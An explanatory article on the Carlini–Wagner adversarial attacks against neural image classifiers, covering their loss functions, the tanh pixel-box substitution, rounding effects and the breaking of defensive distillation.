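# The Carlini–Wagner attacks on image classifiers and the defenses they broke

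## Adversarial examples and the problem the attack solves

The Carlini–Wagner attacks are algorithms that make small changes to an image so that a neural network gives it a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three, each using a different measure of how much an image has changed. Nicholas Carlini was then David Wagner's doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Their immediate aim was to test defensive distillation, a training method that seemed at the time to stop such attacks almost completely. They also hoped that anyone proposing a new defense would try the attacks on it first.

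### A classifier with four pixels

An image classifier takes in pixels and puts out a label. A grayscale image with n pixels is a list x of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a color image has three numbers per pixel. From these the network computes one raw score per class. The raw scores are the logits, Z(x). A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities F(x), which add up to 1:

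F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. For example, a toy classifier might take four-pixel images and compute the logits 10x₂ + x₃ for "cat" and 10x₁ + x₄ for "dog". The image x = (0.50, 0.55, 0.20, 0.20) gets 5.7 for cat and 5.2 for dog, which softmax turns into probabilities of 62% and 38%. Adding the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) changes the logits to 5.3 for cat and 5.5 for dog. The label flips to "dog" at 55%, although no pixel has moved by more than 4% of its range.

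An attacker finds such a δ with the gradient, a list of slopes measuring how fast some quantity rises as each pixel rises. The gradient of dog's lead over cat is (10, −10, −1, 1), so the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. In a real network the slopes differ from one image to the next, but finding them takes little computation, because backpropagation, which supplies the gradients for training, works for pixels as well as for weights.

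In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that large image networks have this weakness too. They altered photographs so slightly that the change was hard to see. In every example they published, AlexNet, a well-known network of the period, labeled the altered photograph an ostrich. Random noise does far less harm. On two small digit-reading networks, noise larger than the adversarial changes caused no errors.

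Researchers disagreed about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues pictured them as rare "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling would hardly ever hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that modern networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values with average weight size m, then shifting every value by ε in the direction that helps the attacker changes the score by εmn. This change grows with n, and a color image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Carlini and Wagner found the linear explanation more convincing, though their attacks do not depend on it.

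### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack must make the classifier output one chosen wrong label t, while an untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner build only targeted attacks because they regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

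Carlini and Wagner also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. They justify this assumption by pointing to transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. An attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, make adversarial examples with full access to it, and use them against the original. How well this works varies a good deal. When Szegedy and colleagues made examples on a digit network with two hidden layers of 200 units, those examples caused 20.3% errors on a similar network with layers of 100 units. Examples made on the smaller network caused 6.6% errors on the larger one.

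### Four ways to measure a change

"Slightly" needs a number. The usual choice is an Lp distance, which for a perturbation δ is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it gives ordinary Euclidean length. L∞ is the limit as p goes to infinity and equals the largest single change. L0 counts the entries that changed, and despite its name it does not come from the formula.

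For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), two entries changed, so L0 is 2. L1 is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. L2 is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. L∞ is 0.04. Other perturbations flip the toy classifier's label as well, and which of them counts as smallest depends on the distance:

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.025, −0.025, −0.025, 0.025) | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
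| (0.06, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An attack designed for one distance can therefore perform poorly when measured by another. The 2016 paper has separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞ and none for L1.

In color images, Carlini and Wagner's L0 distance counts a pixel once if any of its three color values changed. Some earlier work counted each color value separately, so one pixel could add up to 3 to the distance. Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of the three distances they use matches human perception. They chose them because earlier attacks and defenses had used them.

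### The constrained problem and the penalty that replaced it

With a distance D in hand, the attacker's problem takes two lines:

minimize D(x, x + δ)

subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The problem is to find the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier assign it the label t while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. This limit on pixel values is called the box constraint.

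The constraint C(x + δ) = t makes the problem hard to solve. Optimizers for problems of this size work by following slopes, but the label has no slope to follow because it stays constant over most of the space and jumps at the boundary between two classes. On the way from the original toy image to the altered one, the label stays "cat" until it abruptly becomes "dog", with no earlier change to show that the boundary is getting nearer. In a real network, the region of images with label t also has a curved, irregular boundary for which nobody has a formula.

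Szegedy and colleagues got around this by dropping the label constraint and charging a price instead. They solved

minimize c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

where the loss is a smooth quantity that falls as the network leans toward t. A common choice is cross-entropy, −log F(x + δ)ₜ, which is near 0 when the target's probability is near 1 and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. For the optimizer they used L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from its recent gradients and has a version that accepts box constraints directly. The attack usually goes by the optimizer's name.

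The number c sets the weight of the distance relative to the loss. If c is very large, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the total, and the attack fails. If c is tiny, the attack succeeds but does little to keep the distance small. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c to find the closest successful image. Szegedy and colleagues describe this as a search for the minimum c that works, which seems reversed, because their c multiplies the distance and larger values keep the image closer to the original. Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss by the constant instead, so in their version the attacker does want a small value.

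The penalty form would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where the optimizer could get stuck. Neural network losses are not convex, so L-BFGS may return an image farther from the original than necessary, or fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Carlini and Wagner also minimized distance plus a weighted penalty, but much of their improvement comes from using a different penalty, computed from the logits rather than the probabilities.

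### Three other attacks of the time

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Its targeted form is x′ = x − ε·sign(∇loss(x, t)), and the second row of the table above shows one such step with ε = 0.025. The method suits L∞ and is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change. A later iterative version takes many small steps and generally gives better results.

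The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is an L0 attack. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used gradients to score pairs of pixels by how much they raise the target class and lower all the others. They changed the best pair by a large amount, then repeated the process. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen label 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

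*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack, mainly for L2. It approximates the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the network's actual label changes. The toy classifier is linear, so one step gives the true minimum, an L2 length of 0.5/√202, or about 0.035, compared with 0.05 for the perturbation used earlier. On one network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and took about a second per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50.

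### The defense and the test bed

Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network with the same architecture. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Others repeated the MNIST result as "95% to 0.5%". The defense barely reduced accuracy.

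Those figures came from a single attack, JSMA. The researchers ran it on 100 images from each dataset, once for each of the nine wrong labels, and stopped an attempt once it had changed more than 112 input values. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, also tested the fast gradient sign method, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to below 1.5% at the defense's strongest setting. The second attack strengthened the evidence, but neither attack is guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists.

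A network's robustness at an image is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An attack that succeeds at distance d shows that the robustness is at most d, but a failed attack gives no bound in either direction, because a better one might have succeeded. The low attack success rates were therefore equally compatible with a strong defense and with weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner had already found reason to suspect the attacks. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they made a few small modifications to JSMA and reached the chosen label in 96.4% of attempts against distilled MNIST networks. They had repaired only one attack on one dataset, and for the longer paper they wanted attacks strong enough that failure would be evidence of robustness.

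Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on three datasets. MNIST has 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. For both, they copied the network designs from the distillation paper and got 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was poor even for 2016, when the best networks reached 95%, but they wanted to compare their results directly with the defense's. The third dataset was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, where they attacked a ready-made network, Inception v3. Its top-5 accuracy is 96%, meaning the right class is among its five highest-ranked guesses for 96% of images.

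The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target. Turning a 7 into a 1, for example, is easier than turning it into a 6. Carlini and Wagner therefore report three figures. For the average case, they pick the target at random from the wrong labels. For the best case, they attack every wrong label and report the result for the easiest, and for the worst case they report the result for the hardest. Trying all 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet image would have taken too long, so they sampled 100 classes and labeled those results "untargeted" and "least likely" instead of best and worst case. DeepFool cannot target a specific label, so it appears only in the best-case comparison.

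Each run used 1,000 images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, these were the first 1,000 test images. For ImageNet, they were 1,000 images that Inception v3 had labeled correctly, because images the network already gets wrong need no change and would distort the best-case figures. On CIFAR-10, where the network was 80% accurate, about a fifth of the best-case distances are zero. An attempt counted as a success if it produced the target label, however large the change, so the success rates have to be read together with the mean distances.

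## Choosing the loss: seven candidates and the logit margin

The penalty form works only if the attacker can tell from the penalty's value whether the changed image x′ has reached the target label t. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a function f with the property

f(x′) ≤ 0 exactly when C(x′) = t

Such an f can replace the label constraint without changing the problem. They then moved it into the quantity being minimized:

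minimize D(x, x′) + c·f(x′), subject to x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Here c is the trade-off constant. Many functions have the required property, at least roughly, but some work better than others. Carlini and Wagner chose among seven by experiment.

### The seven losses

In the formulas, (e)⁺ means max(e, 0), a function known as a hinge. Softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of the hinge. It equals log 2 at e = 0, so subtracting log 2 makes the result 0 there. As before, F stands for the network's probabilities and Z for its logits.

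| Loss | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | −log F(x′)ₜ − 1 | Cross-entropy for the target |
| f2 | (max over i≠t of F(x′)ᵢ − F(x′)ₜ)⁺ | How far the target's probability trails the best other class |
| f3 | softplus(max over i≠t of F(x′)ᵢ − F(x′)ₜ) − log 2 | The same gap, smoothed |
| f4 | (0.5 − F(x′)ₜ)⁺ | How far the target's probability falls short of one half |
| f5 | −log(2F(x′)ₜ) | The same shortfall on a logarithmic scale |
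| f6 | (max over i≠t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ)⁺ | How far the target's logit trails the best other class |
| f7 | softplus(max over i≠t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ) − log 2 | The same gap in logits, smoothed |

The formulas for f1 and f5 given here correct misprints in the paper. The paper gives f1 as 1 minus the cross-entropy, which rises with the target's probability, so minimizing it would drive the image away from the target. It gives f5 as −log(2F(x′)ₜ − 2), which is undefined because a probability is never above 1, so the number inside the logarithm is never positive.

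The sign errors seem to have arisen when Carlini and Wagner rewrote the losses for a targeted attack. The paper's first version gives the losses for an untargeted attack, in terms of the correct class s. There, f1 is −loss + 1, with the cross-entropy taken for s, and f5 is −log(2 − 2F(x′)ₛ). Both make sense, since an untargeted attack has to push the correct class's probability down.

In corrected form, f2, f3, f6 and f7 meet the stated requirement, apart from exact ties between classes, but f4 and f5 do not. For these two, f(x′) ≤ 0 only when the target's probability is at least ½, which is sufficient for the target label but not necessary. For example, if the class probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the classifier chooses the first class even though its probability is below ½.

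The threshold for f1 depends on the base of the logarithm. It is again ½ in base 2, but with natural logarithms it is 1/e, or about 0.37, and another class may well have a higher probability than that. The added constants do not affect the gradient, so these discrepancies matter only if a program uses the sign of f, rather than the label, to decide whether an attack has succeeded.

### The comparison on MNIST

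Carlini and Wagner tried each loss on 1,000 random instances. They searched for the best c in 20 steps of binary search, and at each step ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size to each variable. One attempt could take 200,000 gradient steps. They chose Adam because ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good solutions but took longer.

Carlini and Wagner compared the losses on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 but published only the MNIST figures, because the losses ranked in the same order on both. The figures below are for the tanh substitution, which keeps pixels between 0 and 1 and is explained in the next section. Each cell gives the mean distance, with the success rate in parentheses.

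| Loss | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

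The means cover only successful attempts, so some are misleading. In the worst case, f2 failed on 82% of attempts and presumably succeeded only on the easy ones, which would explain why its mean of 2.93 is less than half of f6's 6.03. In the average case, f3 and f6 have the same mean, 3.47, although f3 failed more than half the time. Among the four losses that always succeeded, f6 has the smallest mean in all three cases. The method of keeping pixels valid made less difference. In the average case, f6's mean was 3.47 with the tanh substitution, and 4.11 and 3.41 with two kinds of clipping.

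Cross-entropy, the loss most often suggested in earlier work, never failed, while f2, f3 and f4 failed on roughly half of the average-case attempts and more than three quarters of the worst-case ones. These success rates don't support Carlini and Wagner's statement that cross-entropy performed worst of the seven. It was the worst only among the losses that always worked, with an average-case mean distortion about 25% above f6's.

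The remark fits the first version better. In that untargeted comparison, cross-entropy had the largest mean distance, 2.03 against 1.11 for f6, although f3 succeeded only 53% of the time even there. The remark seems to have stayed in the paper when the experiment changed.

The 25% probably overstates the gap as well, because the comparison of losses seems to give squared L2 distances, even though its caption describes them as plain L2 distortion. For the finished L2 attack on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner report mean distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 in the best, average and worst case. Their squares are 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76, close to f6's 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03. This is an inference, and the match is loose enough that the two sets of runs must have differed in their images or settings. If it is right, cross-entropy's adversarial examples were only about 12% farther from the originals than f6's.

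### Why the gradient's size matters

The attacker uses one constant c for a whole run of the optimizer. If the optimizer takes a short step of length ε away from the image, the distance grows by ε and the loss term falls by at most c·|∇f|·ε, where |∇f| is the length of the loss's gradient. The step lowers the total only if c is greater than 1/|∇f|. If c is far greater than that, the distance has little effect on the total, and the optimizer follows whichever direction lowers f fastest, even if a shorter route exists. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore put the best c at about 1/|∇f|. One constant can be right for the whole run only if the gradient stays about the same size.

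To see how the gradient changes, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit changed almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. Because softmax takes the exponential of the logits, the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for much of the way and then climbing steeply. The average gradient of a probability-based loss was about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example.

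That is an increase of about 500,000 times. A constant large enough to get the optimizer moving is then hundreds of thousands of times too large near the end. The constants the search found for f4 averaged about 10⁶, which fits this account. Losses based on logits avoid most of the problem. According to the 2017 paper, logits usually vary over only one order of magnitude, while probabilities vary over several.

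### An example with three classes

Suppose a three-class network gives an image the logits (8, 2, 1), and the second class is the target. The margin, which is also the value of f6, is 8 − 2 = 6. The target's probability is e²/(e⁸ + e² + e¹), or about 0.0025.

If the target's logit rises by a small amount, f6 falls by the same amount, so its gradient with respect to that logit is −1. For f4 the gradient is −Fₜ(1 − Fₜ), which here is again about −0.0025. A loss built on the target's probability thus gives the optimizer about 400 times less to work with than the margin does. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the label unchanged and makes the contrast extreme:

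| Quantity | Logits (8, 2, 1) | Logits (800, 200, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (f6) | 6 | 600 |
| Target's probability | 0.0025 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁶¹ |
| Gradient of f6 in the target's logit | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient of f4 in the target's logit | −0.0025 | about −3 × 10⁻²⁶¹ |
| Gradient of cross-entropy in the target's logit | −0.998 | −1 |

The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a computer stores both the probability and f4's gradient as exactly 0. An attack that minimizes f4 then has no direction to follow. The margin's gradient with respect to the pixels doesn't vanish. It is 100 times larger than before because the logits now respond 100 times as strongly to each pixel, but dividing the constant c by 100 compensates for this.

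### Where cross-entropy fits

Carlini and Wagner apply their explanation to f1 as well as f4, but the last row of the table doesn't support this. Because the logarithm undoes the exponential in softmax, the gradient of −log Fₜ with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − Fₜ), which is close to −1 at the original image.

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, derived the general result. When a network confidently gives an image some label r, the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy with respect to the pixels approaches

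∇Z(x)ᵣ − ∇Z(x)ₜ

This is also the gradient of f6, as long as r is the strongest class other than the target. The two losses therefore have almost the same gradient at the start of an attack. Both lower the current class's logit while raising the target's, which Ozbulak and colleagues show is faster than raising the target's alone.

The MNIST results agree with this algebra better than with the original explanation. The losses that often failed, f2, f3 and f4, are the ones whose gradients shrink with the target's probability. The losses that never failed have gradients near 1 at the start. One of them is f5, whose formula contains a probability, and its average-case figure was 3.58, within about 3% of f6's. So a loss can use probabilities and still work well, provided it takes their logarithm.

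With the misprints corrected, f1 and f5 differ only by an added constant, so their gradients are identical and an optimizer should treat them alike. Yet f1 scored 4.35 and f5 scored 3.58. The two runs must have differed in some way that the formulas don't show, perhaps in how the code computed the loss. The 4.35 is therefore weak evidence against cross-entropy itself.

### What the margin adds

The hinge has its own advantage, visible in a simplified attack that can move the image in only one direction. Suppose moving the image a distance d shrinks the margin from 6 to 6 − 4d, so the target becomes the top class at d = 1.5. The attacker minimizes d² + c·f.

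With f6, any c above 0.75 brings the image to exactly 1.5, where the loss reaches zero and going farther only adds distance. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label changes, so the stopping point depends on c. When only the target and its rival matter, the image stops at 1.5 with c = 1.5 but at about 2.14 with c = 15. A careful search over c can correct for this, which is probably why f5 came so close to f6.

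With f4, the optimizer stalls at a distance of about 0.25 or less unless c is above about 19, even though a c of 3 would be enough to hold the image at the boundary. The extra weight does no harm in one dimension, but an MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and with that many, an overweighted loss can move the image along a needlessly long path.

Carlini and Wagner put hinges in f2, f4 and f6 so that, once the label had changed, the optimizer could not lower the loss further by moving away from the original image. The untargeted form of cross-entropy they tried first has no lower limit, and with it the optimizer found confident but distant adversarial examples.

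Rounding is another reason to prefer logits. Defensive distillation makes a network's logits about a hundred times larger. In exact arithmetic the cross-entropy gradient would not vanish, but a program that computes the probabilities before taking the logarithm cannot compute the gradient, because the target's probability has already been rounded to 0.

Untargeted attacks are more exposed to vanishing gradients because they try to raise the cross-entropy of the correct class, whose gradient is close to zero whenever the network is confident. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network on which the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value, leaving the attack ineffective until the researchers divided the logits by a constant. The margin loss has drawn criticism over scale too. In *Theoretical Analysis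 of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report stronger attacks with a loss that they rescale to limit rounding errors.

The margin loss also helps attacks that don't use gradients. Square Attack tries random changes to an image and uses only the model's scores. In *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), an untargeted Square Attack on ResNet-50, an image classifier, succeeded 98.7% of the time with the margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy. The margin always involves the wrong class that currently scores highest, so the attack has a specific class to push up, while cross-entropy only pushes the correct class down. Giving the cross-entropy attack a well-chosen target in advance raised its success rate to 99.0%. Most of cross-entropy's disadvantage in that experiment therefore came from lacking a target, which a Carlini–Wagner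 attack always has.

For the finished attacks, Carlini and Wagner kept f6 and made one change to it:

f(x′) = max(max over i≠t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

This is the logit-margin loss. It is the same as f6 when the confidence κ is 0, and a larger κ makes the optimizer continue until the target's logit leads by κ. Cross-entropy is poorly suited to reaching such a margin because its gradient fades to zero once the network is confident in the target, as Ozbulak and colleagues point out.

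## Keeping pixel values valid: the tanh substitution and rounding

The penalty handles the label, but the attack must also keep every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1, which is called the box constraint. Adam doesn't enforce such limits by itself, so Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of imposing them. Image files are more restrictive because they store each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels. The attack rounds the pixels to these levels only at the end.

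### Three ways to stay inside the box

The simplest method, projection, resets any pixel above 1 to 1 and any pixel below 0 to 0 after each step. This can interfere with optimizers that use momentum, which carry part of each step over into the next. Suppose a pixel reaches 1 while rising by 0.05 per step. If the optimizer keeps 90% of the previous step and the gradient now contributes −0.01 per step, the next three steps are still upward (0.035, 0.022 and 0.009), and projection cancels each of them. The pixel doesn't start to darken until the fourth step.

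Another method clips inside the function being minimized. The optimizer may give a pixel any value, and the program clips a copy before passing it to the network, so the loss becomes f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). Momentum now works normally, but the loss has flat spots. If a pixel's variable reaches 1.2, the network receives 1, and it would still receive 1 if the variable fell to 1.19. The loss's slope with respect to that variable is therefore zero, even if a much darker pixel would help the attack. Only the distance term can bring the variable back, and only if the program measures distance before clipping.

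The third method, which the finished L2 attack uses, is the tanh substitution:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel. The optimizer searches over w, which has no limits, so any standard optimizer will work. Carlini and Wagner describe the substitution as a smoothed form of clipping. The curve levels off toward black and white but never becomes completely flat.

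### Slow pixels near black and white

The price of the substitution is that pixels near 0 or 1 respond weakly to changes in w. The derivative of tanh(w) is 1 − tanh²(w), and tanh(w) equals 2x′ − 1, so

dx′/dw = ½(1 − (2x′ − 1)²) = 2x′(1 − x′)

The table shows how quickly this falls as a pixel darkens. Bright pixels behave the same way, with 0.99 matching 0.01, for example.

| Pixel x′ | w | dx′/dw | Pixel change for a step of 0.01 in w |
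|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | −1.10 | 0.18 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | −3.45 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

For the same step in w, a pixel at 0.01 moves about 25 times less than a mid-gray one. The difference is larger with ordinary gradient descent. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w is the gradient with respect to the pixel times 2x′(1 − x′), so this factor reduces both the step in w and the pixel change that the step produces. For the same pixel gradient, the pixel at 0.01 therefore moves about 640 times less.

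Adam removes one of the two factors. For each variable, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. As long as the gradient keeps its sign, the step is about the size of the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. This may partly explain why Adam converged faster than ordinary gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner found that in 92% of cases Adam reached 95% of the optimum within the first 1,000 of its 10,000 iterations.

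A slow start does little harm over 10,000 iterations. A pixel at 0.001 needs about 235 steps of 0.01 in w to reach 0.1, while a mid-gray pixel needs about 20 to move equally far. The difference matters more in a short run, because after 50 such steps the pixel at 0.001 has reached only about 0.003.

Other S-shaped curves, such as the sigmoid and arctan, would also keep pixels valid. *Daedalus* (2019), an attack on object detectors, uses tanh because it generally gives larger gradients. Its advantage over the sigmoid is only a matter of scale, because ½(tanh(w) + 1) is the sigmoid of 2w, so doubling the learning rate would make up the difference. Arctan is worse near the ends of the pixel range. At a pixel value of 0.01, its slope is about 0.0003, roughly 60 times smaller than that of the tanh substitution.

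### Exactly black and exactly white

A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 requires an infinite w, and most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0 (black). Carlini and Wagner replace the factor ½ with a slightly larger number so that a finite w can reach both ends. Some programs instead narrow the range of pixel values slightly, multiplying 2x − 1 by 0.999999 before solving for w. A black pixel then starts at 0.0000005, with w at about −7.25.

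Shrinking the pixel values changes the image slightly. With a factor of 0.999999, the difference is thousands of times smaller than one brightness level. A comment in the attack code that Baidu (2019) published describes the reconstructed image as "close but not identical" to the original, and the optimizer measures distance from the reconstruction.

Leaving out the adjustment has a larger effect. The attack library Torchattacks limits 2x − 1 to the range from −1 to 1 but does not shrink it, so black and white pixels get an infinite w. The derivative there is exactly zero, so Adam never changes those pixels. On an MNIST digit, the attack can then change only the gray pixels, mostly along the edges of the strokes. A poor result from such a program could be due to this detail of the code rather than the network's robustness.

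### What the choice was worth

Carlini and Wagner tested every box method with every loss on MNIST. With f6, the logit margin, all three methods succeeded on every attempt, which makes the mean distances comparable:

| Box method | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh substitution | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Projection after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |

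In the average case, clipping produced distances 18% larger than tanh did, which fits the worry about flat spots. Projection produced distances about 2% smaller than tanh did, so its interference with momentum evidently did little harm. If these percentages compare squared distances, as seems likely, the gaps in distance itself are about half as large.

With the weaker losses, tanh had the lowest success rates. In the average case, f2 and f3 each succeeded on 44% of attempts with tanh, 63% with clipping and 74% with projection. This may be because the factor 2x′(1 − x′), which is never above ½, further shrinks gradients that are already tiny. With a good loss, tanh did no better than projection, so the substitution is convenient but isn't what makes the attack strong.

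Later attacks support this, though less directly. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) changed pixel values directly and clipped them after every step. Their untargeted attack, DDN, reached a mean L2 distance of 1.42 on MNIST, against 1.40 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The distances were 0.148 for DDN and 0.154 for Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10, and 0.36 and 0.47 on ImageNet. DDN also uses a different loss and controls the distance differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of replacing tanh with clipping, but they show that an attack can find very close adversarial examples without tanh.

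A cleaner test would compare attacks that differ only in whether they use the substitution. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) included the substitution as an optional part when they split known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks. Across seven datasets, they found that a part's advantage could depend on the data, the attacker's constraints, the model's training and the other parts of the attack. This is a reason not to treat the small MNIST differences as a general ranking.

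Some later attacks build the pixel limits into the projection. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) approximates the class boundary as flat and finds the nearest point on it that is also a valid image. How an attack handles the limits matters more for L1 distance, where the tanh substitution works badly. *Mind the box* (2021) compared exact and approximate projection onto the set of valid images within a given L1 distance of the original. Exact projection made the attacks stronger in almost all cases, because the approximation put some of the permitted images out of reach.

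The substitution is still used. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) adapts it to attacks that may change no pixel by more than ε. It gives each pixel its own lower and upper limit and stretches the tanh curve between them, so the attack doesn't have to clip once to the ε limit and again to the valid pixel range. With ε = 0.03, for instance, a pixel at 0.02 can change by anything from −0.02 to +0.03.

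### Rounding to 256 levels

Ordinary image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so even a valid x′ usually has to be rounded before it can be saved. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the optimization, then round 255x′ to the nearest whole number. Neighboring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.002.

Rounding matters more when the attack spreads its changes thinly. On MNIST, the attack's average L2 distance is 1.76, which over 784 pixels is a root-mean-square change of about 0.063 per pixel, or 16 levels. On ImageNet, the average is 0.96 over 268,203 values, which is likewise about 0.0019 per value, just under the half level that rounding erases. Individual changes may be much larger or smaller. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels, which explains why earlier researchers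 could mostly disregard rounding.

Rounding can also push an image back across the class boundary. With the confidence κ at 0, the attack has no reason to go farther than the boundary, so the target's lead is often very small. Unless the perturbation is tiny, rounding acts much like random noise. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, derived the expected squared L2 distance after rounding a perturbation of length ρ:

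ρ² + n/(12·255²)

The second term corresponds to noise of length 0.03 for an MNIST image and 0.59 for an ImageNet image. The formula fails for very small perturbations, because most of the changes round to zero. On ImageNet-sized images, rounding removes almost all of a randomly directed perturbation shorter than about 0.1.

Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding would "slightly degrade" their adversarial examples, but the loss can be much larger if the examples aren't repaired. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran the L2 attack's official code at its default settings on 100 ImageNet photographs. The attack succeeded on all 100 before rounding and on 10 afterward. Rounding hurt 14 of the 20 tools they tested. They also found users on GitHub asking why their adversarial examples stopped working once saved.

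Zhang and colleagues found that rounding did much less damage. In their untargeted ImageNet test, the Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded every time after rounding, although its mean distance rose from 1.37 to 1.70. They ran it for only 100 iterations per image, which left its perturbations unusually large. A longer run brings the adversarial image closer to the original, so rounding is more likely to undo the attack.

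### Repairing a rounded image

When rounding pixel values to integers makes an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner repair the image with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time and keeps every value an integer.

Suppose the original image has a pixel at level 100, and the target's logit trails the highest other logit by 0.03. Brightening that pixel by one level raises the target's logit by 0.1 relative to the other. The optimizer raises the pixel to 100.4, putting the target ahead by 0.01. Rounding returns the pixel to 100, and the target trails by 0.03 again. The search then tries 101, which puts the target ahead by 0.07. The resulting image is valid and has the chosen label, but its distance from the original has grown from 0.0016 to 0.0039, the smallest change an image file can record.

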